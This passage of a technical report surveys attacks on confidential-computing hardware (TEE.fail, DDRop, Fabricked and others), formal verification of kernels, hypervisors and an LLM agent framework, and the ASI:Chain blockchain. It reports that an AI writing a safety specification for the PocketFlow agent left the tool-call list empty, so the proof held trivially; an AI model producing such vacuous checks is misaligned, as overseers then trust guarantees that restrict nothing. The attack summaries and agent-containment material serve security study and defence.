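where *K* is the secret key. The formula contains no random value or counter. Writing the same data to the same address therefore always gives the same *c*, so someone watching the wires can recognise repeated values. An old *c* also still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't tell whether it is reading current data. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, earlier SGX processors for PCs had stronger protection, but the newer scheme raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

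TEE.fail exploits the first weakness. The team put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. On a fully updated machine, they extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on, which let them sign valid-looking reports for unprotected software. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

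Anyone who owns one suitable server could use this method without going near the victim's machine. They would then have to get the victim to connect to a machine they control, which is easiest in open networks that accept any server with a valid attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the second weakness with an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that drops selected writes to memory so that the processor keeps using old data. The researchers used it to read a protected TDX machine's memory and to make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX has an optional stronger mode that blocks the memory-reading attack but not the attestation attack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published a month earlier, describes TDX hardware as detecting replayed memory, which is not true against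 an attacker with this interposer.

The table below adds an earlier physical attack, Battering RAM, and four attacks that need no added hardware: StackWarp, Fabricked, Skyfall and Mior. In those four, the attacker controls the host's software, as a dishonest cloud provider or an intruder in its systems would. The table draws on Keysight (2025) for Battering RAM, The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) for StackWarp, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* for Fabricked, and The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* for Skyfall and Mior.

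| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Parts | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX memory and SEV-SNP attestation | Physical, on older servers | Under $50 | Out of scope (Intel) |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX and TDX attestation, secrets in SEV-SNP machines | Physical, plus host software | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of programs inside SEV-SNP machines | Host software | None | Patches |
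| Fabricked, April 2026 | SEV-SNP memory and attestation | Host software and start-up firmware | None | Patches |
| DDRop, September 2026 | TDX memory and attestation, with less effect on SEV-SNP | One brief visit, plus host software | $159 | Out of scope |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Secrecy of data in SEV-SNP machines | Host software | None | Patches, some still to come |
| Mior, November 2026 | SEV-SNP memory and attestation | Host software and start-up firmware | None | Patches, some still to come |

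Side channels can leak data even from hardware that works as specified. *SNPeek* (2025) notes that protected virtual machines leave software developers to deal with such leaks, and that their remedies are either too specialised or too slow. In a May 2026 response to research on side channels, AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers to use methods whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. That is practical for a short encryption routine, but much harder for a program that serves a language model. Even splitting a prompt into tokens usually means looking up pieces of the user's text in a table, so the memory accesses depend on the text.

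### Who counts as an attacker?

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD points to an existing technical paper that excludes physical attacks, so the companies didn't invent this limit after the fact. They may also be able to do little for processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption with an update.

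The limit fits poorly with how companies describe services built on these processors. Nvidia treats the cloud provider as untrusted, but the provider owns the building and employs the people who repair the servers. Nvidia lists faulty applications and operators who shut down a workload among the risks its architecture doesn't cover, but it doesn't list physical tampering. In June 2026, the Romanian outlet Capital reported in *NVIDIA Confidential Computing va ajuta la extinderea Private Cloud Compute* that the technology means nobody can see end users' data or chats, not even the system's developers.

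Nvidia's claim could be read as covering only access through software, since its examples of access by the host are memory inspection, disk scraping and debugging tools, which could all be done in software. On that reading, the claim agrees with Intel's and AMD's. But a customer told that the provider is untrusted is unlikely to realize that the guarantee depends on the provider's technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other people who could get the brief access that DDRop needs, including anyone who handles the server in transit and authorities who can compel the provider to open it.

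The manufacturers' reply also doesn't apply to the four of seven attacks in the table that need only software. AMD's attacker model treats the motherboard's start-up firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked broke something the design was supposed to guarantee. AMD patched it, but *Mior* (2026) then broke SEV-SNP by corrupting the processor's internal routing again. A careful verifier can reject machines with outdated firmware, but only once a fix exists. AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware fix for Mior in December, a month after the attack became public.

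Apple's additions for Google Cloud partly address the risk of physical attacks. An attestation key extracted from someone else's Intel server should not work, because Apple's ledger does not list that server and Intel's signature alone is not enough. The ledger probably helps less against a technician who works on a listed machine, so users still depend to some extent on Google's physical security.

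In the invoice example, the evidence would support the claim that the document service keeps the file secret from anyone who controls the provider's software, provided that the firmware has no unpatched flaws, the attested program is sound, and nobody has tampered with the server. A company that can't accept the last condition could use cryptography to split the data among several operators, so that none of them can read it alone. But Forough and colleagues estimate that computing on data protected by such methods takes 100 to 10,000 times as much work, which makes it impractical for interactive use of large models.

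## Machine-checked proofs of components

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct. To show that, someone has to state exactly what the program may do and then prove that it does nothing else.

### Specifications and refinement

A specification states in mathematical form what a component is supposed to do. For a payment service, it might describe a set of unpaid invoices and one operation, "pay", which sends the amount due to the account on file and removes the invoice from the set. It would leave out the database, the connection to the bank and the code that retries a failed request.

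The program *refines* the specification if everything it can visibly do is something the specification allows:

$$\mathrm{Runs}(\text{program}) \subseteq \mathrm{Runs}(\text{specification})$$

Nobody can compare the runs one at a time, so the usual proof works step by step. The engineer first defines which states of the program correspond to which states of the specification. Here, two states correspond when the database rows marked "unpaid" are exactly the invoices in the specification's set. The proof then shows that the starting states correspond, and that whenever the program takes a step from a corresponding state, the specification can take a matching step or stay where it is so that the states still correspond. By induction, this holds for runs of any length, so if the specification can't pay an invoice twice, the program can't either.

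A proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean checks every step of a proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, Isabelle/HOL is designed so that only a small part of it has to be correct, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. A faulty proof therefore fails the check whether a person or a language model wrote it. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, because a proof assistant can't tell whether they match what was intended.

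### How a correct refinement can reveal a secret

Suppose a reporting service holds a secret bit *h* and publishes a bit *l*. Its specification permits either output:

$$l := 0 \;\sqcap\; l := 1$$

The symbol ⊓ leaves the choice to whoever writes the program. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) points out that one valid refinement is *l* := *h*, which reveals the secret.

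| | Possible outputs if *h* = 0 | Possible outputs if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Program *l* := 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program *l* := *h* | 0 | 1 |

Both programs refine the specification, because refinement requires only that a program's outputs in each column be among those the specification allows there. Secrecy requires the two columns in a row to match. They match for the specification but not for *l* := *h*, which removes a different output from each column.

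*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) observes that refinement generally preserves safety properties but not security properties, which researchers call the refinement paradox. "Never pay an invoice twice" is a safety property. It survives refinement because a single run is enough to break it, and refinement adds no new runs. The paper also suggests that "paradox" may be too strong a word, since refinement preserves what a specification describes and isn't meant to preserve properties of the specification itself.

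The invoice assistant can pay five suppliers in any order, which is a larger version of the same choice. A specification that allows every order also allows a program that encodes a secret in the order of its payments.

Secrets can also leak through details that a specification omits. *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2020) gives the example of a client that has to send a server a confidential message. An encrypted channel between the two computers seems to meet the specification, but other programs on either computer may be able to read the message before encryption or after decryption. The specification treats each computer as a single unit, so it cannot describe that attack.

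### Keeping secrets through refinement

One fix is to replace the free choice in the specification with a coin toss, so that *l* is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the value of *h*. An implementer could resolve the free choice in any way, but must preserve the probabilities of the coin toss. This rules out the program *l* := *h*, but also the harmless program that always publishes 0.

Carroll Morgan's repair is more selective. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) summarises it as a restriction on refinement, under which the program may reveal no more about the secret than the specification does. Morgan tracks a "shadow", the set *H* of values that the secret could still have, given everything an observer has seen. A secure refinement must not shrink it:

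$$H_{\text{specification}} \subseteq H_{\text{program}}$$

*H* is {0, 1} both after the specification runs and after *l* := 0, so Morgan's rule accepts *l* := 0. After *l* := *h*, an observer who sees a 1 knows that *H* is {1}, so the rule rejects *l* := *h*. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, formalised the shadow in Isabelle and used its equivalence to noninterference to work out when a refinement is secure.

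Information-flow control by construction, the step-by-step method of Runge and colleagues, avoids the paradox by assigning a secrecy level even to parts of the program that are not yet written. Under its rules, a low-secrecy part cannot be filled with *h*, which is high-secrecy.

The rules also prevent leaks through shared objects. If a program creates a low object for an account balance and stores it in a high field of a customer's card, it has both a low and a high reference to the same object. Anyone with the low reference could then read a secret written through the high one. The rules allow the assignment only if the object can never change or no other mutable reference to it exists.

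Programs that run at the same time can also observe each other partway through an operation. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kernel that lets one thread (a running sequence of instructions) send messages to another if a policy permits it. An insecure version of the "send" operation adds one to a counter of attempts, checks the policy, and subtracts one again if the policy forbids the message. The counter then ends where it started, so a proof that covers only the states before and after the operation would miss the leak. But a receiver running on another processor core can read the counter in between, so a forbidden sender can signal one bit by choosing whether to attempt a send.

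Sun and colleagues therefore classify every step of the program. A step must either change nothing that any thread can observe or match a particular step of the specification taken by the same thread. The counter's increase matches nothing in the specification, and the receiver can see it, so the proof fails. They also require that if program states *s*₁ and *s*₂ correspond to specification states σ₁ and σ₂, then for every thread *d*

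$$s_1 \sim_d s_2 \iff \sigma_1 \sim_d \sigma_2$$

where ~ means that *d* can't tell the two states apart. This prevents the proof from ignoring a variable that some thread can read.

The method supports policies that allow data to be released only through a chosen intermediary. Sun and colleagues found that it added little work to an ordinary refinement proof. They applied it to a sealed-bid auction and to message passing in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep aircraft applications apart. The multicore version of the standard had two covert channels that researchers had already reported in the single-core version. Sun and colleagues proved a corrected design secure, but they didn't model timing and assumed that secrets never affect which thread runs next.

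Compilation is also a refinement step, and it can undo a programmer's precautions. In *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019) describe a program that uses a secret key and then overwrites it with zero. Nothing reads the variable again, so a correct compiler may delete the overwrite to save time, leaving the key in memory. Namjoshi and Tabajara propose that the compiler produce evidence, each time it runs, that it has introduced no leaks that were absent from the source code. A separate program checks this evidence, so nobody has to prove the compiler correct.

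### The seL4 kernel

Every program on a machine depends on the operating system's kernel, so the kernel is an obvious candidate for proof. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the code that needs the processor's full privileges and leaves file systems, networking and drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel's size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

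In 2009, the team completed the first major theorem, functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. Later theorems concern security. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that a correctly configured kernel stops one program from changing another's data without authorisation, interfering with its access to resources or learning its secrets. The secrecy proof avoids the refinement paradox because the specification leaves no choice open if an unauthorised program could observe the outcome. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced that the secrecy proof also covers 64-bit Arm processors.

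According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the guarantees extend to the compiled machine code on two types of processor, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. Automatic tools compare the compiler's output with the meaning the proof gives to the C code, so the guarantees on these processors do not depend on trusting the compiler.

The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, *n*. Splitting a system into *k* independent parts could then reduce the work from *n*² to

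$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k}$$

which he calls highly optimistic, because specifying the connections between parts adds work. seL4 itself is hard to split, since its functions depend heavily on one another.

The seL4 Foundation publishes the assumptions behind the proofs. The proofs assume, among other things, that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the processor's caches are managed properly, and that the hardware works as described. They also assume that devices able to access memory without going through the processor either are absent or behave properly. The secrecy theorem does not cover timing channels.

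Two of the limits matter a good deal for AI services. The verified kernel uses a single processor core, whereas servers have many, and GPUs and fast network cards access memory directly. A company therefore can't install seL4 on an ordinary AI server and get all its guarantees. It could more plausibly use seL4 on a small system, such as the machine that runs the payment rule.

### Amazon's hypervisor and policy language

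Amazon moved the code that keeps customers' virtual machines apart into a small component of its hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it wrote in Rust and designed for proof from the start. Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this component, and that the component now runs on all of Amazon's Graviton5 servers.

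In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues described about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle. The proofs establish that the covered operations follow their specification, always finish, and can't misuse memory. One theorem, similar to noninterference, shows that a virtual machine's state stays hidden from an observer except where the policy allows its release. Another shows that operations on one machine don't change the private state of others.

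The proofs cover creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but not yet managing PCI devices, which include most accelerators and network cards. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the processor are correct. Amazon calls this the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. *Formalization of security* (2026) records an earlier proof of secrecy and integrity for a model of KVM, a widely used hypervisor, so Amazon's work is new mainly because it verifies a component that a large provider actually uses. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

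Amazon took a less laborious approach with Cedar, the policy language that its agent gateway uses. *How We Built Cedar* (Craig Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote a simple, executable model of the language and proved properties of it, including that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. They tested the faster Rust program that customers use, rather than proving it correct, by running it and the model on huge numbers of random inputs and investigating every disagreement. The proofs exposed four bugs and the testing another 21. Together, the proofs and testing are strong evidence that Cedar applies a company's rules correctly.

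### PocketFlow, a verified agent framework

PocketFlow is a very small framework for building agents, whose loop moves from one task to the next according to the action chosen. Moon and Varshney (2026) produced what they believe is the first deductive proof of such a framework, described in *Containment Verification*. They wrote the verified version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used Dafny's compiler to translate it into Python.

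The proof treats the language model as a procedure with no body that may return any action at all. It therefore has to hold for every possible sequence of actions, including the worst ones, and needs no premise about how the model was trained or how capable it is. Dafny checked that every step of the loop matches a step of an abstract specification, and that the specification enforces three rules:

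- The agent reads files only within a chosen folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps.

These rules are much weaker than the payment rule. If "pay" is on the list, the second rule allows a payment to account 8820. Moon and Varshney's method can handle rules about the values in a call, so a stricter policy is possible, but someone would have to write and prove it. The first rule may also be weaker than it looks, because the theorem tests whether a file's path starts with the folder's name. If that test is a plain text comparison, the path `/work/../payroll` passes it for the folder `/work`, even though `..` leads back out of that folder. Other code would have to simplify paths before the test.

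Claude models wrote the specification and proof in a seven-stage process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning. An AI that can see a program may write a specification that just restates what the program does, so the model that stated the safety property was given only the interface and a template. Later stages could not weaken the property. The process also created two broken versions of each proof, one with its main content removed and one with a plausible mistake added, and continued only if Dafny rejected both. After a failure, the AI could repair the proof but was not allowed to change the theorem.

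Moon and Varshney ran the process four times, on two example agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through an agent in under three seconds.

The guarantee applies at the "typed action boundary", the interface through which the model's choices reach the framework, which accepts only four kinds of action. It does not cover anything that bypasses this boundary, such as a tool that opens its own network connection, or bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", the boundary offers hardly any protection, because a command can do almost anything. The guarantee also does not cover content, so an agent could follow all three rules and still give its user a false answer.

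### How verified systems fail

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested how reliable such guarantees are in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the original teams had verified.

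**Wrong specifications.** The ARINC 653 standard describes 57 services in more than 100 pages of prose. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) wrote a formal specification of much of the standard and compared it with the code of three kernels. They found six covert channels in the standard and the kernels. A kernel that followed the standard exactly would still have leaked information through any channel the standard required.

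An AI-written specification for PocketFlow failed differently. One example agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. In a comparison run, Moon and Varshney let the AI see the program while it stated the safety property, and it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The theorem that every listed call had approval was then true for any agent, because there were no calls to check, and it didn't limit which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed all the tests with damaged versions. When the AI couldn't see the program, it used the tool-call field for documents, so the theorem did restrict them.

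Programmers have to justify Rust's "unsafe" blocks by hand, and their assumptions can be false. In December 2025, Linux kernel maintainers recorded the first vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code, CVE-2025-68260. An unsafe block in Binder, a driver that passes messages between programs, removed an item from a list on the assumption that the item was in that list or in none. Another function could move the item to a temporary list and then release the lock protecting it. Two threads could then change the same links at once and crash the kernel.

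Even a formal description of hardware can be wrong. While proving a small operating system correct in 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*). A valid proof based on the faulty part of that model could still have led to a wrong prediction about a real chip.

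**Unverified neighbouring code.** The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in its start-up code, in assumptions about hardware and compilers, and in configurations that the proofs don't cover, such as the multicore version. That record comes from the kernel's own developers, but it fits what Fonseca and colleagues found as outside researchers. It suggests that testers of a verified system should concentrate on its connections to everything else.

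### Can AI make proof cheap enough?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work is the best evidence that an AI programming agent can be used to verify a system that wasn't designed with proof in mind. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, and the work exposed 11 bugs in it.

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
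| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | 11 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Lowest level covered | C code | Machine code on a model of the processor |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Secrecy between programs | Proved later | Not proved |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times seL4's ratio, partly because it covers much more detail of the hardware. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. The theorem also covers an unverified program inside a sandbox, which can print anything but can change only files that it received already open. This is close to what a company needs for running an agent's code.

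At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argued that formal methods are finally ready for real products. According to the abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry, and most of the remaining obstacles come from awkward tools and a reluctance to support customers.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, think the shortage is of precise specifications. An AI can't prove a program correct unless someone has described exactly what the program should do and how the layers beneath it behave. Proving that a hypervisor written in Rust securely confines an untrusted AI would require tested mathematical descriptions of the processor, Rust, the compiler's intermediate language, and how the pieces are linked and loaded. They report that each description has taken a substantial group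 of researchers many years. Different parts of GCC, a standard C compiler, even rely on incompatible ideas of what a pointer is.

The xv6 project supports much of this argument. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from a processor model that others had built, added their own models of memory and devices, and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The AI saved them most of the work of proving, but considerably less of the work of deciding what to prove. PocketFlow shows that a model can also draft a specification, but the empty list of tool calls shows why somebody has to check the draft.

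Specification can become less of a limit over time, because people can reuse a good description of a processor or a language indefinitely, spreading the work of writing it across projects, and AI may help to write and test new ones. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend that developers start now with partial specifications that a computer can run as tests, much as Amazon did for Cedar, and attempt proofs later where the extra assurance is worth the effort.

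The payment service is a good candidate for such a proof because its rule and its program could both be short. With today's AI models, the company could probably afford to prove that the code follows the rule, but it would still have to test the database, the operating system and the connection to the bank.

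## ASI:Chain: a decentralised network of AI services built on these claims

Most of the designs above protect one agent, one service or one company's systems. ASI:Chain applies the same ideas to a network of AI services that strangers can join. It is a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep and update under common rules. Its developers want AI agents to use it to pay one another, share data and carry out contracts without a central operator.

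The main organisation behind it is SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded to develop decentralised artificial general intelligence. SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS together form the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. The ASI Alliance unveiled the chain's development network, or DevNet, in Lisbon on 13 November 2025. It began as a closed beta. Now anyone can run a validator, a computer that helps decide which transactions are valid, according to ASI Alliance's *What makes the ASI:Chain Public DevNet different from a typical testnet?*

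A test network and then a main network are supposed to follow. In April 2026, the roadmap in ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* marked the DevNet items as completed and most items for the first test network as in progress. No news of a test network launch had appeared by early December 2026.

### Channels as capabilities

Programs on the chain run in Rholang, a language that DL News traces to an earlier blockchain called RChain. Rholang is based on the rho calculus, a small mathematical model of programs that run at the same time and send one another messages. Greg Meredith, who founded the Alliance's development partner F1R3FLY, published the calculus with Matthias Radestock in 2005. It has one main rule:

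$$\mathrm{for}(y \leftarrow x)\,P \;\mid\; x!(Q) \;\longrightarrow\; P\{@Q/y\}$$

The bar means that the two programs run side by side. The first waits for a message on channel *x*, and the second sends *Q* on that channel. The message then disappears, and the first program continues as *P*, with @*Q*, the name made from *Q*, in place of *y*.

A program can use a channel only if it has the channel's name, so a name can serve as a capability. The ASI Alliance describes such references as unforgeable keys that a holder can delegate, limit or revoke, and contrasts them with global permission lists. In simplified Rholang, the company's accounts program could give the invoice assistant permission to make one payment like this:

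```
new pay in {
  for (order <- pay) { check_and_send(order) }
  | assistant!(*pay)
}
```

The first line creates a new channel, the second waits for an order on it, and the third sends the channel's name to the assistant. The waiting program accepts only one message, so the assistant can't pay twice through this channel. A macaroon needs a separate check to prevent a second payment. If the assistant has passed the channel's name to another agent and both send an order, either order may arrive first.

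The names must also be hard to obtain. In the rho calculus, anyone who knows *Q* can write the name @*Q*, so anyone could use a channel named after the word "payments". Rholang's `new` creates a name that other programs can't construct. Even then, the example is safe only if nobody else can listen on the channel called `assistant`, because whoever receives the message gets the right to pay.

### From MeTTa to Rholang

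The Alliance wants developers to write contracts and agents in MeTTa, a language that SingularityNET created for AI reasoning. A MeTTa program matches patterns in a store of facts and rules and rewrites what it finds. It can also inspect and change itself while it runs. There is an early version of a compiler that translates MeTTa into Rholang. In April 2026, however, the chain's wallet accepted only Rholang, with MeTTa due to follow "shortly".

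*Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the translation should do. It describes a running MeTTa program by four collections of terms: its input *i*, its stored knowledge *k*, its working memory *w* and its output *o*. Each collection becomes a channel, and each term in it becomes a message on that channel. For example, the command to store a new fact *t* becomes a program that waits for the command on channel *i* and then sends *t* on channel *k*. An attacker who obtained the name of channel *k* could therefore add a false account number for a supplier without going through the program's input.

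Their main theorem concerns two MeTTa states, *S*₁ and *S*₂:

$$S_1 \approx S_2 \iff [\![S_1]\!] \approx [\![S_2]\!]$$

Here ⟦*S*⟧ is the translation of *S*, and ≈ means that an observer can't tell two programs apart by their behaviour. If two states differ only in a secret and look alike in MeTTa, their translations also look alike, so the compiler has not introduced the kind of leak that ordinary refinement permits. But the theorem as stated compares programs running on their own, so it doesn't establish that they still look alike when running beside other programs, as they would on a public network. It also concerns only the translation, so a contract that pays the wrong account in MeTTa would still do so in Rholang.

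*Meta-MeTTa* gives only a short sketch of the proof, and no proof assistant has checked it as far as the paper shows. The paper itself contains a small example of why that matters. A second version of MeTTa, meant for decentralised networks, charges an account for each step of a computation. If an account holds *e* and adding two values costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, the new balance should be *e* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂). The printed rule is equivalent to

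$$e - c_1 + c_2$$

With a balance of 10 and costs of 3 and 5, the account should end with 2, but this rule leaves it with 12. The same rule gives the total charge as *c*₁ + *c*₂, so the error is almost certainly a missing pair of brackets. It doesn't mean that the chain's software makes the same mistake. Still, anyone who tried to prove by machine that running a program never increases the account's balance would have found the error.

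### Types that describe behaviour

An ordinary type system can stop a program from adding a number to a word. ASI:Chain's designers want types that also describe what a program does over time (behavioural types) and how it divides into parts that run side by side (spatial types). A checker would reject a contract before deployment if it might deadlock, contain a harmful race condition or leak funds.

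In a deadlock, each program waits for the other. Suppose the payment service won't issue a reference number until it receives an approval, and the approval service won't approve anything without a reference number:

$$\mathrm{for}(a \leftarrow \mathit{approval})\,\mathit{ref}!(r) \;\mid\; \mathrm{for}(b \leftarrow \mathit{ref})\,\mathit{approval}!(\mathit{ok})$$

Neither program can proceed, although each looks reasonable alone. A behavioural type would record that each sends only after receiving, and the checker could detect the circular wait when someone tried to connect them. A race occurs when the result depends on which message arrives first, as with the two agents that share a payment channel. Funds leak if, for instance, a contract holds money that only a message on a certain channel can release, and the contract gives that channel's name to the wrong program.

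Types can also express a security policy. If *N* is the set of channels on which the payment service may take orders, a policy for the service *P* could be

$$P : \Box\,\big(\forall n \notin N:\ P \text{ does not receive on } n\big)$$

where □ means "now and at every later step". *Policy as Types*, a 2013 paper by Meredith, Mike Stay and Sophia Drossopoulou, worked out this approach for the rho calculus. It treats a policy for an object-capability system as a type, so that checking the type of a program amounts to proving that the program obeys the policy.

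The same result is not yet available for MeTTa. Meredith and colleagues state that their semantics doesn't cover typed versions of the language. They leave spatial and behavioural types to future work and suggest deriving them from the semantics by a general method. The ASI Alliance says that MeTTa can already generate both an interpreter and a "provably sound" type system from a formal description of a language. The Alliance's April roadmap does not list a type checker as either finished or planned.

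Two difficulties would remain even with a checker. First, no program can decide every question about how other programs will behave, so the checker would have to reject some safe contracts or leave some properties unchecked. Second, the Alliance promotes agents that rewrite their own logic, and a check before deployment covers such an agent only if the type also restricts any code the agent may write later. LLMbda's theorem holds for code written during a run, so a language can have this kind of guarantee, but somebody would have to prove it for MeTTa.

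### "Mathematically proved" and "no guarantees"

In April 2026, the Alliance announced a partnership with Matterhorn, whose tool lets people create blockchain programs (smart contracts) by describing them in ordinary language. Chainwire's *ASI Alliance and Matterhorn Launch Vibecoding for Web3, with Safety Infrastructure* (2026) presents the partnership as a way to make AI-generated contracts safe enough to trust. Khellar Crawford of SingularityNET has said that safety on the chain is mathematically proved, while Matterhorn states that it gives no guarantees.

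Crawford is talking about the platform and its languages, and Matterhorn about its own product, so the two statements are compatible. Software companies routinely disclaim guarantees, so Matterhorn's statement isn't evidence that its tool is unsafe. But a customer who relied on Crawford's statement could easily think it covered a contract written with the tool. If someone asks Matterhorn for a program that pays the account printed on each invoice, the program could be free of deadlocks and races and still send €4,200 to account 8820.

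Crawford's statement also goes further than the published work, which contains a proof sketch for the translation and no type system for MeTTa. Goertzel argues for a narrower claim in *DeAI After Mythos*, writing that it is no longer enough to call a system "provably secure by design" in a general way. For complex software, people can prove only limited properties of a defined trusted base under stated assumptions. Wallets, bridges to other blockchains, key management and software updates lie outside the formal core, and Goertzel expects attackers to concentrate on them.

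Goertzel therefore proposes four commitments for ASI:Chain:

- Define the smallest possible trusted base and publish it.
- Extend the proofs from types to permissions, including how programs issue, narrow, delegate and revoke them, and how permissions move between parts of the network.
- Give every connection to outside software its own controls.
- Combine proofs with continuous scanning, monitoring and secure updates.

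These, together with a list of threats, would supply most of what a complete claim needs. Goertzel suggests publishing them in a security scope document once the project reaches its test network, so there is not yet a published *A* or *T* to test the claim against.

### Splitting control of an AI's reasoning

Goertzel has also proposed a way to stop people from stealing a powerful AI that runs across the network. Anyone can copy open software, so someone could take part of a decentralised AI, remove its beneficial goals and run it for harmful purposes. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, wants the whole network to have abilities that no stolen part retains. If θ is the level of ability at which a copy could cause a catastrophe, the aim is

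$$\text{ability of any stolen part} \;<\; \theta \;<\; \text{ability of the whole network}$$

The proposal focuses on inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses which step to take next. Goertzel considers this the hardest part of logic-based AI. A system has to learn it from experience, and lessons from many subjects combined should be more useful than lessons from a single subject.

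The network would store what it has learned by secret-sharing. In the simplest version, a program splits a secret number *s* among three computers by choosing two random numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and setting

$$s_3 = s - s_1 - s_2 \pmod p$$

for some large prime *p*. All three shares add up to *s*, but any two of them reveal nothing about it. The computers can also calculate with shared numbers without reassembling them. To add two secrets, for example, each computer adds its own shares. Methods that extend this to any calculation are called secure multiparty computation. The network would use them to work out the next reasoning step and reveal only that step, so the full controller would never exist in readable form on any machine.

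Because such methods are slow, Goertzel would do most reasoning in the ordinary way and protect only a small set of important choices. A step would need approval from computers that match the knowledge it draws on, so a question involving both biology and chemistry might need a minimum number of reputable machines from each field. Goertzel also argues that the protection could reduce ability only slightly if at least one of the nearly best ways to reason is hard to copy, but nobody has shown that such a method exists.

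Goertzel acknowledges other limits. Attackers could form an authorised group by corrupting enough of the computers or creating fake identities. They could also collect the network's answers over a long time and train an imitation on them, which Goertzel calls the real remaining attack. One debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form would defeat the scheme. The network would have little protection early on, before it had learned much, and an authorised group could still use it for harm. Goertzel has only begun the mathematics, and the roadmap does not include the proposal.

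### The best case for the project

ASI:Chain tries to enforce rules on machines that belong to someone else, a problem that most of the other designs leave open. On a blockchain, every validator applies the same rules. If a firm altered its own copy of the software to ignore a capability, the other validators would reject its transactions, as long as not too many validators colluded. The paying company could then rely on a rule without trusting the firm or its hardware.

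The languages suit that aim because authority comes from holding a name, communication is explicit, and the rho calculus is built to describe programs that run concurrently. Meredith and colleagues add that a written semantics lets several teams build compatible software and prove it correct, so the network need not depend on one team's code. The approach may also be gaining value. Goertzel points out that AI has made software flaws much easier to find, and that one Anthropic model has found thousands of serious ones. This favours systems whose structure leaves fewer flaws to find.

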